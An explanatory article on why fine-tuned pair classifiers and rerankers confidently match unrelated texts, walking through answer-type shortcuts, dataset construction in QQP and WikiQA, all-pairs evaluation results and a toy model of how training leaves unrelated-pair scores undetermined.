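# Why fine-tuned text classifiers confidently match unrelated texts: answer type and other surface cues

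## What does a pair classifier decide, and what counts as a shortcut?

A pair classifier is a model that takes two texts and outputs the probability that they stand in a given relation. The relation may be that two questions posted on a question-and-answer site mean the same thing, or that a sentence answers a question. Since about 2018, the usual way to build one has been to take a transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a text together, and train it further on labelled pairs. Such classifiers score well on their benchmarks, but Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, found that state-of-the-art models accept some pairs of unrelated texts. In question answering, the wrongly accepted sentence often contains something of the same type as the answer, even when the rest of it is unrelated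 to the question.

Large language models have not displaced these classifiers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts the time for one decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds for a small specialised model and half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes its answer out word by word. The difference matters for search engines and content filters because they make a great many such decisions.

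### From two texts to a probability

Most of the controlled evidence on these errors comes from BERT, a transformer from Google, and its close relatives. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages, the first of which, pretraining, needs no human labels. The pretraining text is about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In one task, 15% of the word pieces are picked at random and most of them are blanked out, and the model is trained to predict the originals from the words on either side. In a second task, the model is given two sentences and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the pairs it did, and in the other half it was a random sentence from the corpus. BERT got 97% to 98% of these right. Pretraining therefore includes many unrelated pairs, so it is a little surprising that BERT has trouble with them after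 it is trained to find duplicates.

The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers add one small output layer to the pretrained network and train every parameter, including the pretrained ones, on labelled examples of a single task. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's accelerators for any of their results.

For a pair task, BERT takes both texts as one input. A special token goes at the front, a separator token goes between the texts, and each word piece carries a mark for the text it belongs to. In every layer, an operation called self-attention lets the representation of each word draw on every other word in either text. After the last layer (the twelfth, in the smaller BERT), the vector at the front token stands for the pair as a whole. Call it h. The output layer reduces it to one number, the logit, and a squashing function turns the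 logit into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. Devlin and colleagues compute one score per label and normalise the scores. With two labels, this gives the same probability as a single logit z equal to the difference between the two scores.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each matching pair and −log(1 − p) for each non-matching pair. The loss for a matching pair is 0.69 if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01. The loss depends only on the probability and the label, so any feature of the joined text that moves z in the right direction on the training pairs will reduce it, even if a person wouldn't regard that feature as a reason for the two texts to match.

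Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, call this joint arrangement a cross-encoder. The alternative, the bi-encoder, turns each text into a vector on its own and then compares the two vectors. In the version that Mussmann and colleagues use,

p = σ(w · cos(e(x₁), e(x₂)) + b)

where e(x) is the vector for text x, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, σ is the squashing function from above, and w and b are learned numbers, with w positive. Everything the model computes about the pair has to pass through that one cosine.

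Bi-encoders are attractive because they are fast. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process all 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder computes 10,000 vectors in about five seconds and compares them in almost no additional time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the bi-encoder as less accurate because it cannot use all the interactions between one text's words and the other's. The difference in accuracy varies. On a standard test of sentence similarity, Reimers and Gurevych found that the two performed about equally well when trained only on that test's own data. On arguments about a topic absent from training, the cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the bi-encoder's.

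Search systems therefore tend to use both a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. In the pipeline that *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates, a bi-encoder picks 30 candidates and a cross-encoder rescores only those. The cross-encoder rarely receives a wholly unrelated passage, so a weakness on such passages can go unnoticed. Newer rescoring models start from large language models. *BioELX* (2026) describes one, Qwen3-Reranker, that scores a pair from its logits for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Like BERT, it takes two texts and returns one score.

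### Four tasks

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a set of over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each pair labeled as duplicates or not. When Quora announced the data, it gave the example of two questions that should share one page. One asks for the "most populous" American state and the other for the state with "the most people". Many of the non-duplicates are on similar topics.

WikiQA is a test of answer sentence selection, the task of deciding whether a given sentence answers a given question. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, took 3,047 real Bing queries and paired each with the sentences of one Wikipedia summary. For "Who wrote second Corinthians?", the summary's first sentence describes the epistle as the eighth book of the New Testament and is labeled no. The second sentence names Paul the Apostle and "Timothy our brother" as its writers and is labeled yes. Only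 1,473 of the 29,258 sentences are answers, and nearly two-thirds of the questions have no answer among their sentences.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. The model receives a question and a Wikipedia passage and must mark the words that answer the question. For example, a question about a passage on the singer Beyoncé is "When did Beyoncé release Dangerously in Love?", and the answer is "2003". BERT gives each word in the passage one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end. A SQuAD model is therefore not strictly a pair classifier, but it is relevant here because it receives the question and passage together, as a WikiQA model does, and because some of the most careful experiments on answer type used SQuAD passages.

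The last task is natural language inference. The model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral), given another sentence, the premise. In an invented example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and is neutral towards "The man is famous". The two main datasets are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI (also called MNLI), with 430,000 pairs from several genres of speech and writing.

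### Answer type

The answer type of a question is the kind of thing it asks for. The question word is often enough to determine it. The examples below come from an older draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2019).

| Question word | Expected type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| who | person or group | Who founded Virgin Airlines? |
| when | date or time | When did Beyoncé release Dangerously in Love? |
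| where | place | Where is the Louvre Museum located? |
| how many | number | About how many soldiers died in World War II? |
| what or which, with a noun | whatever the noun names | What kind of nuts are used in marzipan? |

The mapping has exceptions. "Who was Confucius?" calls for a short biography rather than a name. Looking for a name or a number also doesn't help to identify sentences that give a reason or a definition. Yang and colleagues sorted the WikiQA questions with an automatic classifier, which put half of them in the classes for people, places and numbers, and 36% in the class for descriptions. A crude check for names and figures could therefore work for only some of the WikiQA questions.

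Question-answering systems before BERT used answer type explicitly. Jurafsky and Martin describe systems that classified the question by the type of answer it called for, searched for passages, and could then discard any passage that contained nothing of that type. Later stages used other evidence, such as how many of the question's keywords a passage contained and how close together they were. The type check was sound because it was used to rule passages out, and a sentence that answers a "who" question nearly always mentions a person.

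A text can contain the right type of answer without answering the question. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" mentions a person but doesn't say who wrote Second Corinthians. The old systems relied on keyword counts to reject such sentences. Answer type is a useful cue, but the type matching behind these errors uses it in place of a relevance check, so the model accepts a text because it contains something of the right type.

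### Artifacts and shortcuts

The terms "artifact" and "shortcut" are easy to confuse in this literature. An artifact is a pattern in a dataset, created by how people built it, that makes the label predictable without the skill the task should test. A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that works on the training distribution but fails in cases where the intended rule would still work.

One can find an artifact by counting, without training a model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data and models, reproduces such a count for MNLI. Among pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. Answering "entailment" for all of them would therefore be right 89% of the time, without any inference. The count doesn't show whether a particular model follows this rule. According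 to the survey, researchers usually check that by testing the model on data from which they have removed the correlation.

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a shortcut that involves answer type. The question is when the magazine *Scholastic* began. The intended way to answer it is to work out that several phrases in the passage refer to the same magazine, and that "come out" and "begun" describe the same event. But the passage contains only one time expression, September 1876, so a rule that returns any date for a "when" question also gets the right answer.

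In the Beyoncé passage, whether the type rule is enough depends on the question. Houston, Texas, is the only place mentioned, so the rule is enough for the question of where she grew up. The question about her album is harder because the passage also includes her date of birth and mentions the late 1990s.

A correct answer about *Scholastic* therefore says little about how the model got there. Lai and colleagues use a criterion that compares two sets of questions: a model has learned a shortcut when it answers most of the questions that the trick can solve and does worse on those that need the real skill. (They call the first set "shortcut questions", which is a description of the data. A model that never uses the trick would still face shortcut questions.)

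Answer type is less clearly an artifact than word overlap in MNLI, because real answers to "who" questions name people in any dataset. But a dataset's makers do control whether type alone is enough to identify the answer. If every candidate sentence comes from a page on the right subject, as in WikiQA, a model has little need to learn what the right subject is.

### Precision, recall and average precision

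A pair classifier gives each pair a probability of matching and accepts the pair if that probability is above a chosen threshold. A false positive is an accepted pair that does not match, and a confident false positive is one that the model gave a high probability. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that match, and recall is the share of matching pairs that the classifier accepts.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, of which 4 match, and we sort them by the model's probability, highest first. In the first ranking below, the matches are at ranks 1, 4, 10 and 40, and the threshold accepts the top ten pairs. Three of those ten match, so precision is 0.30. They are three of the four matches, so recall is 0.75. Average precision does not depend on a threshold. It is the mean of the precision at the rank of each true match, which here is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10 + 4/40) / 4 = 0.475. This is also the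 area under the curve of precision against recall, since each match adds the same amount of recall.

If the model now gives very high probabilities to 20 unrelated pairs it used to rank far down the list, every match drops 20 places and 30 pairs pass the same threshold.

| Ranks of the four matches | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 10, 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 99.2% | 0.475 |
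| 21, 24, 30, 60 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 97.2% | 0.074 |

Twenty confident mistakes among 996 non-matching pairs lower accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, by two points. They lower average precision by more than four-fifths because they rank above every matching pair.

Accuracy becomes less informative as matches become rarer. Mussmann and colleagues point out that if one pair in 10,000 matches, a classifier with 50% precision has an accuracy of 99.99%. At 50% precision, there are as many false positives as true positives, so the total number of errors (false positives plus missed matches) equals the number of matches, or one pair in 10,000. A classifier that rejects every pair has the same accuracy. This problem arises in an all-pairs test, which scores every possible pairing of the test texts.

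Average precision uses only the order of the pairs. Halving all the probabilities leaves it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a model's confidence is justified. It also depends on which pairs are in the list. The usual score for WikiQA, mean average precision, is calculated from the ranking of each question's own candidates, about ten sentences from one page, and then averaged over questions. A model can therefore score very well without ever having to rank an answer above a sentence on another subject.

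## What happens when the classifier is shown unrelated pairs?

Mussmann and colleagues ran an all-pairs test on four models that did well on QQP and WikiQA. Average precision was at most 2.4% on either task.

The test resembles how people would use such a model, because almost none of the pairs they would give it match. A site merging duplicate questions has to compare each new question with all the old ones, and a system that answers questions from a large collection has to search the whole collection.

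### The all-pairs test

To build the QQP test, Mussmann and colleagues divided the questions into training, development and test groups, keeping any two questions paired in the original data in the same group. They then paired every test question with every other test question. For WikiQA, they paired each test question with every sentence in the whole dataset. They also put the source article's title in front of each sentence to give the model some information about where it came from.

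| | QQP test | WikiQA test |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 43,413 | 293 |
| Non-matching pairs labeled in the original data | 60,575 | 5,872 |
| All possible pairs | 8.5 billion | 17 million |
| Share of all pairs that match | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 57,000 |

No one could label 8.5 billion pairs by hand, so the researchers inferred the labels. In QQP, if question A duplicates B and B duplicates C, they also counted A and C as duplicates, which raised the number of matching pairs in the full dataset from 149,263 to 228,548. They counted every other pair as non-matching. In WikiQA, they counted a pair as a match only if the original annotators had labeled it as one. Some of the inferred labels must be wrong, since two people can ask the same thing on Quora without anyone noticing, and these errors make a model look worse than it is.

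Mussmann and colleagues fine-tuned the base-sized versions of BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT as cross-encoders on the original training pairs. They fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

Counting the true matches that a model accepts is easy, because there are only 43,413 to score. An exact count of the false positives would require running a cross-encoder on all 8.5 billion pairs, which would take one graphics processor about 15 months at the speed Reimers and Gurevych estimated.

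A random sample takes less work but is unreliable. Suppose there are 10 billion non-matching pairs and the model wrongly accepts one in a million, for a total of 10,000 errors. A random sample of a million pairs will contain no errors about 37% of the time, and the estimate will be zero.

Mussmann and colleagues therefore treated similar and dissimilar texts separately. They used BERT, before any fine-tuning, to find "nearby" pairs, meaning pairs of texts with similar vectors. The QQP test has 12.8 million nearby non-matching pairs, and they scored all of these. They scored only a random sample of the remaining non-matching pairs and scaled up the result:

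estimated false positives = F_near + (N_rest / n) × F_sample

F_near is the number of nearby non-matching pairs that the model accepts. N_rest is the number of other non-matching pairs, n is how many of those are sampled, and F_sample is the number of sampled pairs that the model accepts. If the sample held a million pairs out of 8.5 billion, for example, each sampled error would count as 8,500 errors. The estimate is right on average. It varies less than an estimate from a purely random sample because errors are much more common among nearby pairs, where the count is exact.

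### Benchmark scores and all-pairs scores

In the table below, the benchmark score is accuracy for QQP and mean average precision for WikiQA.

| Task | Model | Benchmark score | All-pairs precision at 20% recall | All-pairs average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | BERT | 82.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| QQP | XLNet | 83.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 84.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| QQP | ALBERT | 79.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
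| WikiQA | BERT | 79.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| WikiQA | XLNet | 80.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| WikiQA | RoBERTa | 84.6% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| WikiQA | ALBERT | 78.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Poor training doesn't explain the low all-pairs scores. RoBERTa scored 84.6% on WikiQA, while the best earlier result without extra question-answering data was 83.6%. The QQP accuracies are below the roughly 90% such models usually reach, partly because Mussmann and colleagues kept all the test questions out of training. The same RoBERTa code reached 91.5% on the usual split.

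On both tasks, RoBERTa had the best benchmark score, but BERT had the best average precision on all pairs.

An average precision of 2.4% is still far above chance. A random ranking of the QQP pairs would score about 0.0005%, which is the share of pairs that match. Any classifier loses precision when matches become this rare, even if it has no special trouble with unrelated texts. So the drop from 82.5% to 2.4% does not by itself show that BERT handles unrelated questions badly.

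A comparison with a bi-encoder is more informative. Mussmann and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as a bi-encoder on the same QQP pairs, and its average precision was 15.4%. At 20% recall, its precision was 29.3%, compared with the cross-encoder's 3.0%. Matches were equally rare for both models, so rarity can't explain why the cross-encoder accepted about 13 times as many false matches. Mussmann and colleagues suggest that comparing two vectors carries over better to unrelated questions. On WikiQA, however, the bi-encoder did no better than the cross-encoder, with an average precision of 2.2%. (Retraining the bi-encoder on better-chosen pairs helped on both tasks, as a later section describes.)

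### How rare errors outnumber the matches

At 20% recall, BERT finds about 8,700 of the 43,413 duplicate pairs in QQP. Its precision is 3.0%, so it accepts about 289,000 pairs in total, of which about 281,000 are false matches. There are 8.5 billion non-matching pairs, so BERT wrongly accepts roughly one in 30,000 of them.

An error rate of one in 30,000 still produces many false matches, because each question is compared with so many others. The 8.5 billion pairs come from about 130,000 questions, and each question gets on average about 4.3 false matches and 0.13 true ones. Someone using this model to find duplicates would have to read more than 30 suggestions for each real duplicate, and would still miss 80% of the duplicates.

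The problem would barely show up in a test set of ordinary size. If random non-matching pairs replaced the roughly 60,000 labeled non-matching pairs in the QQP test set, BERT would wrongly accept about two of them. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem even on the full set of pairs, where it is about 99.996%.

The WikiQA numbers are smaller but show a similar pattern. At 20% recall, BERT accepts about 59 true matches and 840 false matches, or one error per 20,000 non-matching pairs. ALBERT accepts about 8,300 false matches, or one error per 2,000 non-matching pairs.

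### The false matches themselves

Mussmann and colleagues print five of the false positives, all from BERT.

| Task | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" | "How do I solve puberty problem?" |
| QQP | "What will 10000 A.D be like?" | "Does not introduction of new Rs.2000 notes ease carrying black money in future?" |
| QQP | "Can a person with no Coding knowledge learn Machine learning?" | "How do I learn Natural Language Processing?" |
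| WikiQA | "where does limestone form?" | A glacier cave is "a cave formed within the ice of a glacier" |
| WikiQA | "what is gravy made of?" | Amaretto "is made from a base of apricot pits or almonds" |

They call these errors confident but don't give the probabilities. Each pair scored above a threshold that only a fifth of the true matches pass, so BERT ranked it above the other 80%. For QQP, that threshold must be well above a probability of 0.5. BERT's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the benchmark was 77.3%, which requires a recall of at least 63%, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 BERT finds far more than a fifth of the matches.

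Wrong labels might have accounted for many of the apparent errors, so the researchers checked some by hand. They took the QQP model and random seed that had done best on the development set, with 8.2% precision at 20% recall, and read 50 of its apparent false positives from the nearby pairs and 50 from the random sample of other pairs. The model was wrong in 72% of the nearby cases and 92% of the random ones. The rest were duplicates that had not been labeled as such. Correcting for these raised the estimated precision only to 9.5%.

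The correction removes about 15% of the apparent false positives. It would remove 28% if they were all nearby pairs and 8% if none were, so roughly a third must be nearby pairs. The other two-thirds must be pairs whose vectors were not close even before fine-tuning. BERT accepts about one in 300 of the nearby non-matching pairs and only about one in 100,000 of the others, but the others contribute more errors because there are almost 700 times as many of them.

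### What the errors say about answer type

The paper notes, in one sentence, that the WikiQA sentences the classifier wrongly accepts often contain something of the same type as the answer. The limestone question asks for a place, and its matched sentence mentions the inside of a glacier. The gravy question asks for ingredients, and the Amaretto sentence lists some.

This is the researchers' interpretation of the errors, and they give no count, so "often" could mean most of the WikiQA errors or a fifth of them. Their hand-labeling covered only QQP, which they chose because it had more borderline cases. Even a count would need a comparison, because many Wikipedia sentences mention a place, and some of the sentences that a model wrongly accepts for a "where" question will mention one by coincidence. If the model is matching on answer type, places should be more common in the sentences it accepts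 than in the ones it rejects.

Both printed WikiQA errors also contain a second possible cue, a shared verb. The limestone question has "form" and the glacier sentence has "formed", while the gravy question has "made of" and the Amaretto sentence has "made from". A model that matched verbs and ignored answer type could accept both sentences, so the examples are consistent with type matching but don't distinguish it from word overlap.

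Answer type explains the QQP errors less well. It does fit the questions about seasonal affective disorder and puberty, which both ask for a way to deal with a problem. But the question about the year 10000 calls for a description, while the one about banknotes calls for a yes or no. Both refer to the future. The machine learning question also calls for a yes or no, while its partner asks for a method, though these two are at least on related subjects. Mussmann and colleagues mention answer type only for WikiQA.

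### Questions paired with themselves

BERT also sometimes fails to match a question with itself. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) fine-tuned BERT on QQP, reaching 90.1% accuracy, and then tested it on pairs made by repeating the same question. BERT labeled 2.4% of these identical pairs as non-matches. A simple baseline that compares the words and two-word phrases in each text labeled none of them as non-matches.

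Chen and colleagues also checked how often a labeled pair scored higher than its first question paired with itself. True duplicates did so in 30.5% of cases, and non-duplicates in 0.97%. The team repeated the comparison on PAWS-QQP, a dataset of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words, often with some swapped around. There, non-duplicates outscored the identical pair 43.2% of the time.

They describe the competing sentences as randomly selected, but the sentences came from QQP's labeled pairs, where non-duplicates are often on similar topics. The result is therefore less like the all-pairs test than the description suggests, and the 0.97% mostly concerns similar questions with different meanings. Still, the score is not a dependable measure of how close two meanings are, because it is sometimes higher for a different question than for a duplicate.

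BERT's score also depends on which question comes first. Reversing the order changed 3.7% of the decisions, although order doesn't affect whether two questions mean the same thing. A bi-encoder that uses one network for both texts gives a pair the same score in either order. It also gives identical texts identical vectors, whose cosine is 1, the maximum. Cross-encoders can learn to recognise identical texts too. When Chen and colleagues added identical pairs to the training data, BERT recognised every one of them.

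### Rerankers that score thousands of documents

More recent evidence comes from search, where a fast model called a retriever finds candidate documents and a slower one called a reranker (usually a cross-encoder) rescores them. Engineers typically give the reranker 100 or 1,000 candidates. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, raised the number to more than 5,000. The retriever puts the most similar documents first, so a longer list contains more documents that have little to do with the query.

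They tested four rerankers, from Jina, BAAI, Cohere and Voyage AI, with three retrievers. The eight datasets included scientific claims, company filings and technical documentation. They measured the share of relevant documents that the reranker placed in the top ten. With a perfect reranker, that share would never fall as the list of documents to rerank grew longer.

| Result | 60 experiments on academic data | 27 experiments on company data |
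|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped for at least one list length | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It helped, and was never worse than the retriever alone | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It helped, but was worse than the retriever alone on the longest list | 53.3% | 44.4% |
| It helped, and was best on the longest list | 3.3% | 14.8% |

Jacob and colleagues also had each reranker score every document, not just those selected by a retriever. Of the later experiments, this is the closest to the all-pairs test. In many settings, the rerankers did worse than embedding models, which are bi-encoders, just as BERT's cross-encoder had done worse than a bi-encoder on QQP.

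Jacob and colleagues attribute many of the rerankers' errors to what they call phantom hits, which are irrelevant documents that a reranker puts above the right one despite having no apparent connection to the query. In one example, the query is a claim about how a molecule binds to two human ion channels. The retriever ranked the correct paper first and a trial of an exercise programme for older people 3,646th. The reranker moved the exercise trial up to third and the correct paper down to 35th. Rerankers could also lose points for finding relevant documents that no one had labeled, but Jacob and colleagues looked through the rankings by hand and concluded that this did not explain the errors.

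The examples of phantom hits are less clear-cut than the name suggests. Jacob and colleagues looked for them among queries where a longer list had made the results worse, and don't report how common such hits are. One phantom hit describes a sink with a built-in dishwasher, but its title is about a mouse model of cancer, and the query was a medical claim. Another pairs a claim about proteins in human cells with a paper on cell division. Only the exercise trial seems to have almost nothing in common with its query.

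Phantom hits are not evidence for type matching either, because all three printed examples come from a dataset whose queries are scientific claims. These claims aren't questions about a person, place or date, so they have no answer type for a document to match.

In one case the researchers had removed many irrelevant documents from a large biology collection to save on computing, which should have made the search easier. The retriever seemed to benefit more than the rerankers. Jacob and colleagues suggest that rerankers may handle similar but wrong documents better than random ones. They suspect that rerankers are trained on too few unrelated documents, which is close to the explanation Mussmann and colleagues give for QQP and WikiQA.

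Longer lists didn't hurt every system. On the company data, reranking kept helping when the retriever was BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 was a weak retriever there, so it often placed relevant documents far down its list. Jacob and colleagues also tested a different kind of reranker by giving GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, 20 documents at a time and asking it to rank them. Its results kept improving as the list grew to 1,000 documents, the most they tried.

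Part of that success may be due to the program keeping the retriever's order for a group of 20 documents when GPT-4o-mini's output for them was unusable. Almost all of these failures occurred when the model judged that none of the documents were relevant. A cross-encoder has to score every document, so it has no similar way to leave a group of irrelevant documents in the retriever's order.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

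Longer lists still hurt some rerankers. *BRIGHT+* (2025) reports that a small cross-encoder, MiniLM, made little difference when reranking 10 candidates and did worse with 100. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 real web queries with lists of up to 1,000 candidates, using GPT-4o-mini to judge relevance. A longer list generally improved results for the query "who sings the song 8675 jenny", but sometimes worsened them for "where is the clackamas county fair held?"

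Huo and colleagues calculate that choosing the best list length for each query would improve the quality of the top ten results by more than 7%, with the reranker scoring only a fifth as many candidates. But this choice is made with hindsight, and picking the best of many lengths for each query would yield some improvement even if a longer list only added random variation.

Shorter lists usually cause no trouble. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) describes AI agents that search for information over several steps. Reranking 20 candidates instead of 10 raised the share of relevant documents that one agent found by 6%, and going from 20 to 50 added another 2%. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches social media claims to scientific papers, and its results were similar with anywhere from 20 to 100 candidates. These findings don't conflict with what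 Jacob and colleagues found at 5,000 candidates, because the top 50 or 100 from a decent retriever are rarely unrelated to the query.

Some rerankers that use large language models also get worse with longer lists, possibly for another reason. In a test in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), Microsoft's language model Phi-4 did well with few candidates but fell clearly below the retriever with 100. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that the benefit of more candidates levelled off or reversed after 30 on one test and 40 on another. That reranker reads all the candidates in one input, and the paper suggests that the input became too long. A decline with longer lists is therefore not always a sign of phantom hits, although a cross-encoder that reads one document at a time doesn't have this input-length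 problem.

Cross-encoders can also score lower than bi-encoders for reasons unrelated to phantom hits. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) covers 551 search tasks, including some with computer code, long documents and more than 40 languages. BAAI's reranker, which Jacob and colleagues had also tested, averaged 63.1 points out of 100, below the best bi-encoder's 65.5. The language-model-based Qwen3-Reranker scored 68.0. On short texts in several languages, BAAI's reranker scored 67.4 and the best bi-encoder 65.9. Whether a reranker outperforms a bi-encoder therefore depends on the kind of text as well as how closely it relates to the query.

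The newest rerankers have not had a comparable test on unrelated documents. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) compared models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters on ten collections. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Reranker raised the average quality of the top ten results from BM25's 43.2 points to 59.4. On Touché, a collection of arguments, BM25 scored 44.2 and every reranker made the results worse. But each model reranked only BM25's top 100 candidates, which were chosen because they share words with the query. Even if all 100 were unrelated, a model with BERT's error rate on QQP would produce only one false match in 300 queries.

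## Why do the training pairs teach answer type and not relevance?

In both WikiQA and QQP, nearly every training pair consists of two texts on the same or similar subjects, so a classifier trained on these pairs almost never has to reject a text for being about something else. In WikiQA, answer type often separates the sentences that answer a question from those that don't, so using it lowers a model's training loss.

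Dataset makers start from pairs that already look promising because random pairs rarely match. Someone labeling random pairs of the QQP training questions that Mussmann and colleagues used would have to read about 300,000 pairs to find one duplicate.

### How WikiQA and QQP got their non-matching pairs

Yang and colleagues took WikiQA's questions from Bing's logs for May 2010 to July 2011. They kept queries that looked like questions, came from at least five people, and led to clicks on Wikipedia. Each question's candidate sentences came from the Wikipedia page people had clicked on. Paid workers marked the sentences that answered the question, and each unmarked sentence formed a non-matching pair with the question.

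This design solved a problem with an older dataset, QASent, in which every candidate had to share a content word with the question. On QASent, counting shared words worked better than neural networks that represented whole sentences. WikiQA has no such requirement, and about a fifth of its answers share no content words with their questions. Counting shared words worked much less well there, with a mean average precision of 0.49, compared with 0.62 for a neural network. But because all the candidates for a question came from one page, they all had the same subject.

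The WikiQA training set has 1,040 matching and 19,320 non-matching pairs, out of 56 million possible pairings of its questions with the dataset's sentences. Mussmann and colleagues added article titles to the sentences, which gave the model an easy way to check each sentence's subject. But in training, the title always came from the page people had clicked on for that question, so the model never had to reject a sentence because of its title.

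It is unclear how often answer type separates the two classes in WikiQA. It does in the Second Corinthians example, where both sentences are about the epistle but only the answer names a person. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that a WikiQA sentence isn't guaranteed to contain a plausible answer, but it doesn't count how many lack one. It does cite a figure for another dataset with automatically generated non-matching pairs, where 65% of those pairs had no plausible answer in the text. The figure for WikiQA could be quite different.

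Answer type is also less useful for some questions than others. In a biography, nearly every sentence mentions a person, so checking for a person does little to identify the answer to a "who" question. Another question asks how long *I Love Lucy* was on the air, and a simple check for a length of time would miss the answer because it gives the dates of the first and last broadcasts.

Quora says it added non-duplicates to QQP because its original sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates. One source of the added pairs was "related questions" on similar topics, but Quora doesn't name the others.

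Some of the non-duplicate pairs in QQP are unrelated, though such pairs are scarce. In a copy of QQP on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, one pair combines a question about how a name affects a blog's audience with a question about why video games are addictive. Another non-duplicate pair is much more closely related, with one question about studying Marathi literature for an exam and the other about getting notes on Kannada literature for the same exam. The training set has 132,796 labeled non-duplicates, out of 38 billion possible pairs.

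Mussmann and colleagues attribute the low precision on all pairs to the non-matching pairs in the training data. That data already included every known match among the training questions, so a shortage of matches can't be the cause. Training on random non-matching pairs also raised the cross-encoder's precision on QQP, as a later section describes.

### A toy model

A small invented example illustrates how training can leave the score of an unrelated pair undetermined, but it is not a measurement of BERT.

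Suppose a classifier receives only two facts about a question and a sentence. T is 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 if they are not. A is 1 if the sentence contains something of the right answer type and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes

z = b + w_T · T + w_A · A

where b is the bias, a constant that applies to every pair. As in BERT's output layer, the squashing function turns z into a probability p. As in WikiQA, every training pair is on topic, so T is always 1. Suppose that half of the sentences with the right type are answers, but only 1% of those without it. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these two rates, which requires

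b + w_T + w_A = 0 (for a probability of 0.5)

b + w_T = ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.6 (for a probability of 0.01)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w_A = 4.6. The training data fix the sum of b and w_T, but not how much each contributes. That depends on the training procedure, which repeatedly changes each number in proportion to its gradient:

gradient for b = average of (p − y)

gradient for w_T = average of (p − y) · T

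Here y is 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. Since T is 1 in every training pair, the two gradients are always identical. If b and w_T both start at zero, they stay equal and finish at −2.3 each. The model then gives these scores:

| Pair | T | A | z | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, right type | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| On topic, wrong type | 1 | 0 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated, right type | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
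| Unrelated, wrong type | 0 | 0 | −2.3 | 0.09 |

The unrelated sentence with the right type scores 0.91, compared with 0.50 for an on-topic sentence with the right type. The model learned a negative weight, w_T, for being on topic because most training pairs without the right type don't match, and w_T provides half of the reduction in their scores.

The figure of 0.91 depends on arbitrary choices about how we code topic and where its weight starts. Suppose we replace T with a feature that is 1 for unrelated pairs and 0 for on-topic ones. This feature is 0 throughout training, so its weight stays at zero, and the unrelated pair with the right type scores 0.50. If we code topic as +1 and −1 instead, the same pair scores 0.99. If we keep the original coding but start w_T at 10, it ends at 2.7 and the pair scores 0.06. All four versions fit the training data equally well. Because the training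 data contain no unrelated pairs, they give no reason to prefer one of these scores over another.

Unlike the toy model, which starts from zero, BERT was pretrained partly to tell real next sentences from random ones, so it starts fine-tuning with some information about topic. It also rejects nearly all unrelated pairs, whereas the toy model would accept every one with the right answer type. The toy model can explain why the training data didn't correct BERT's remaining errors, but it can't predict how many there would be.

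### Plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues designed SQuAD 2.0 so that answer type would not reveal the label. In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its passage, so a model could choose the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that the passage supported it. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions whose passages don't contain the answer.

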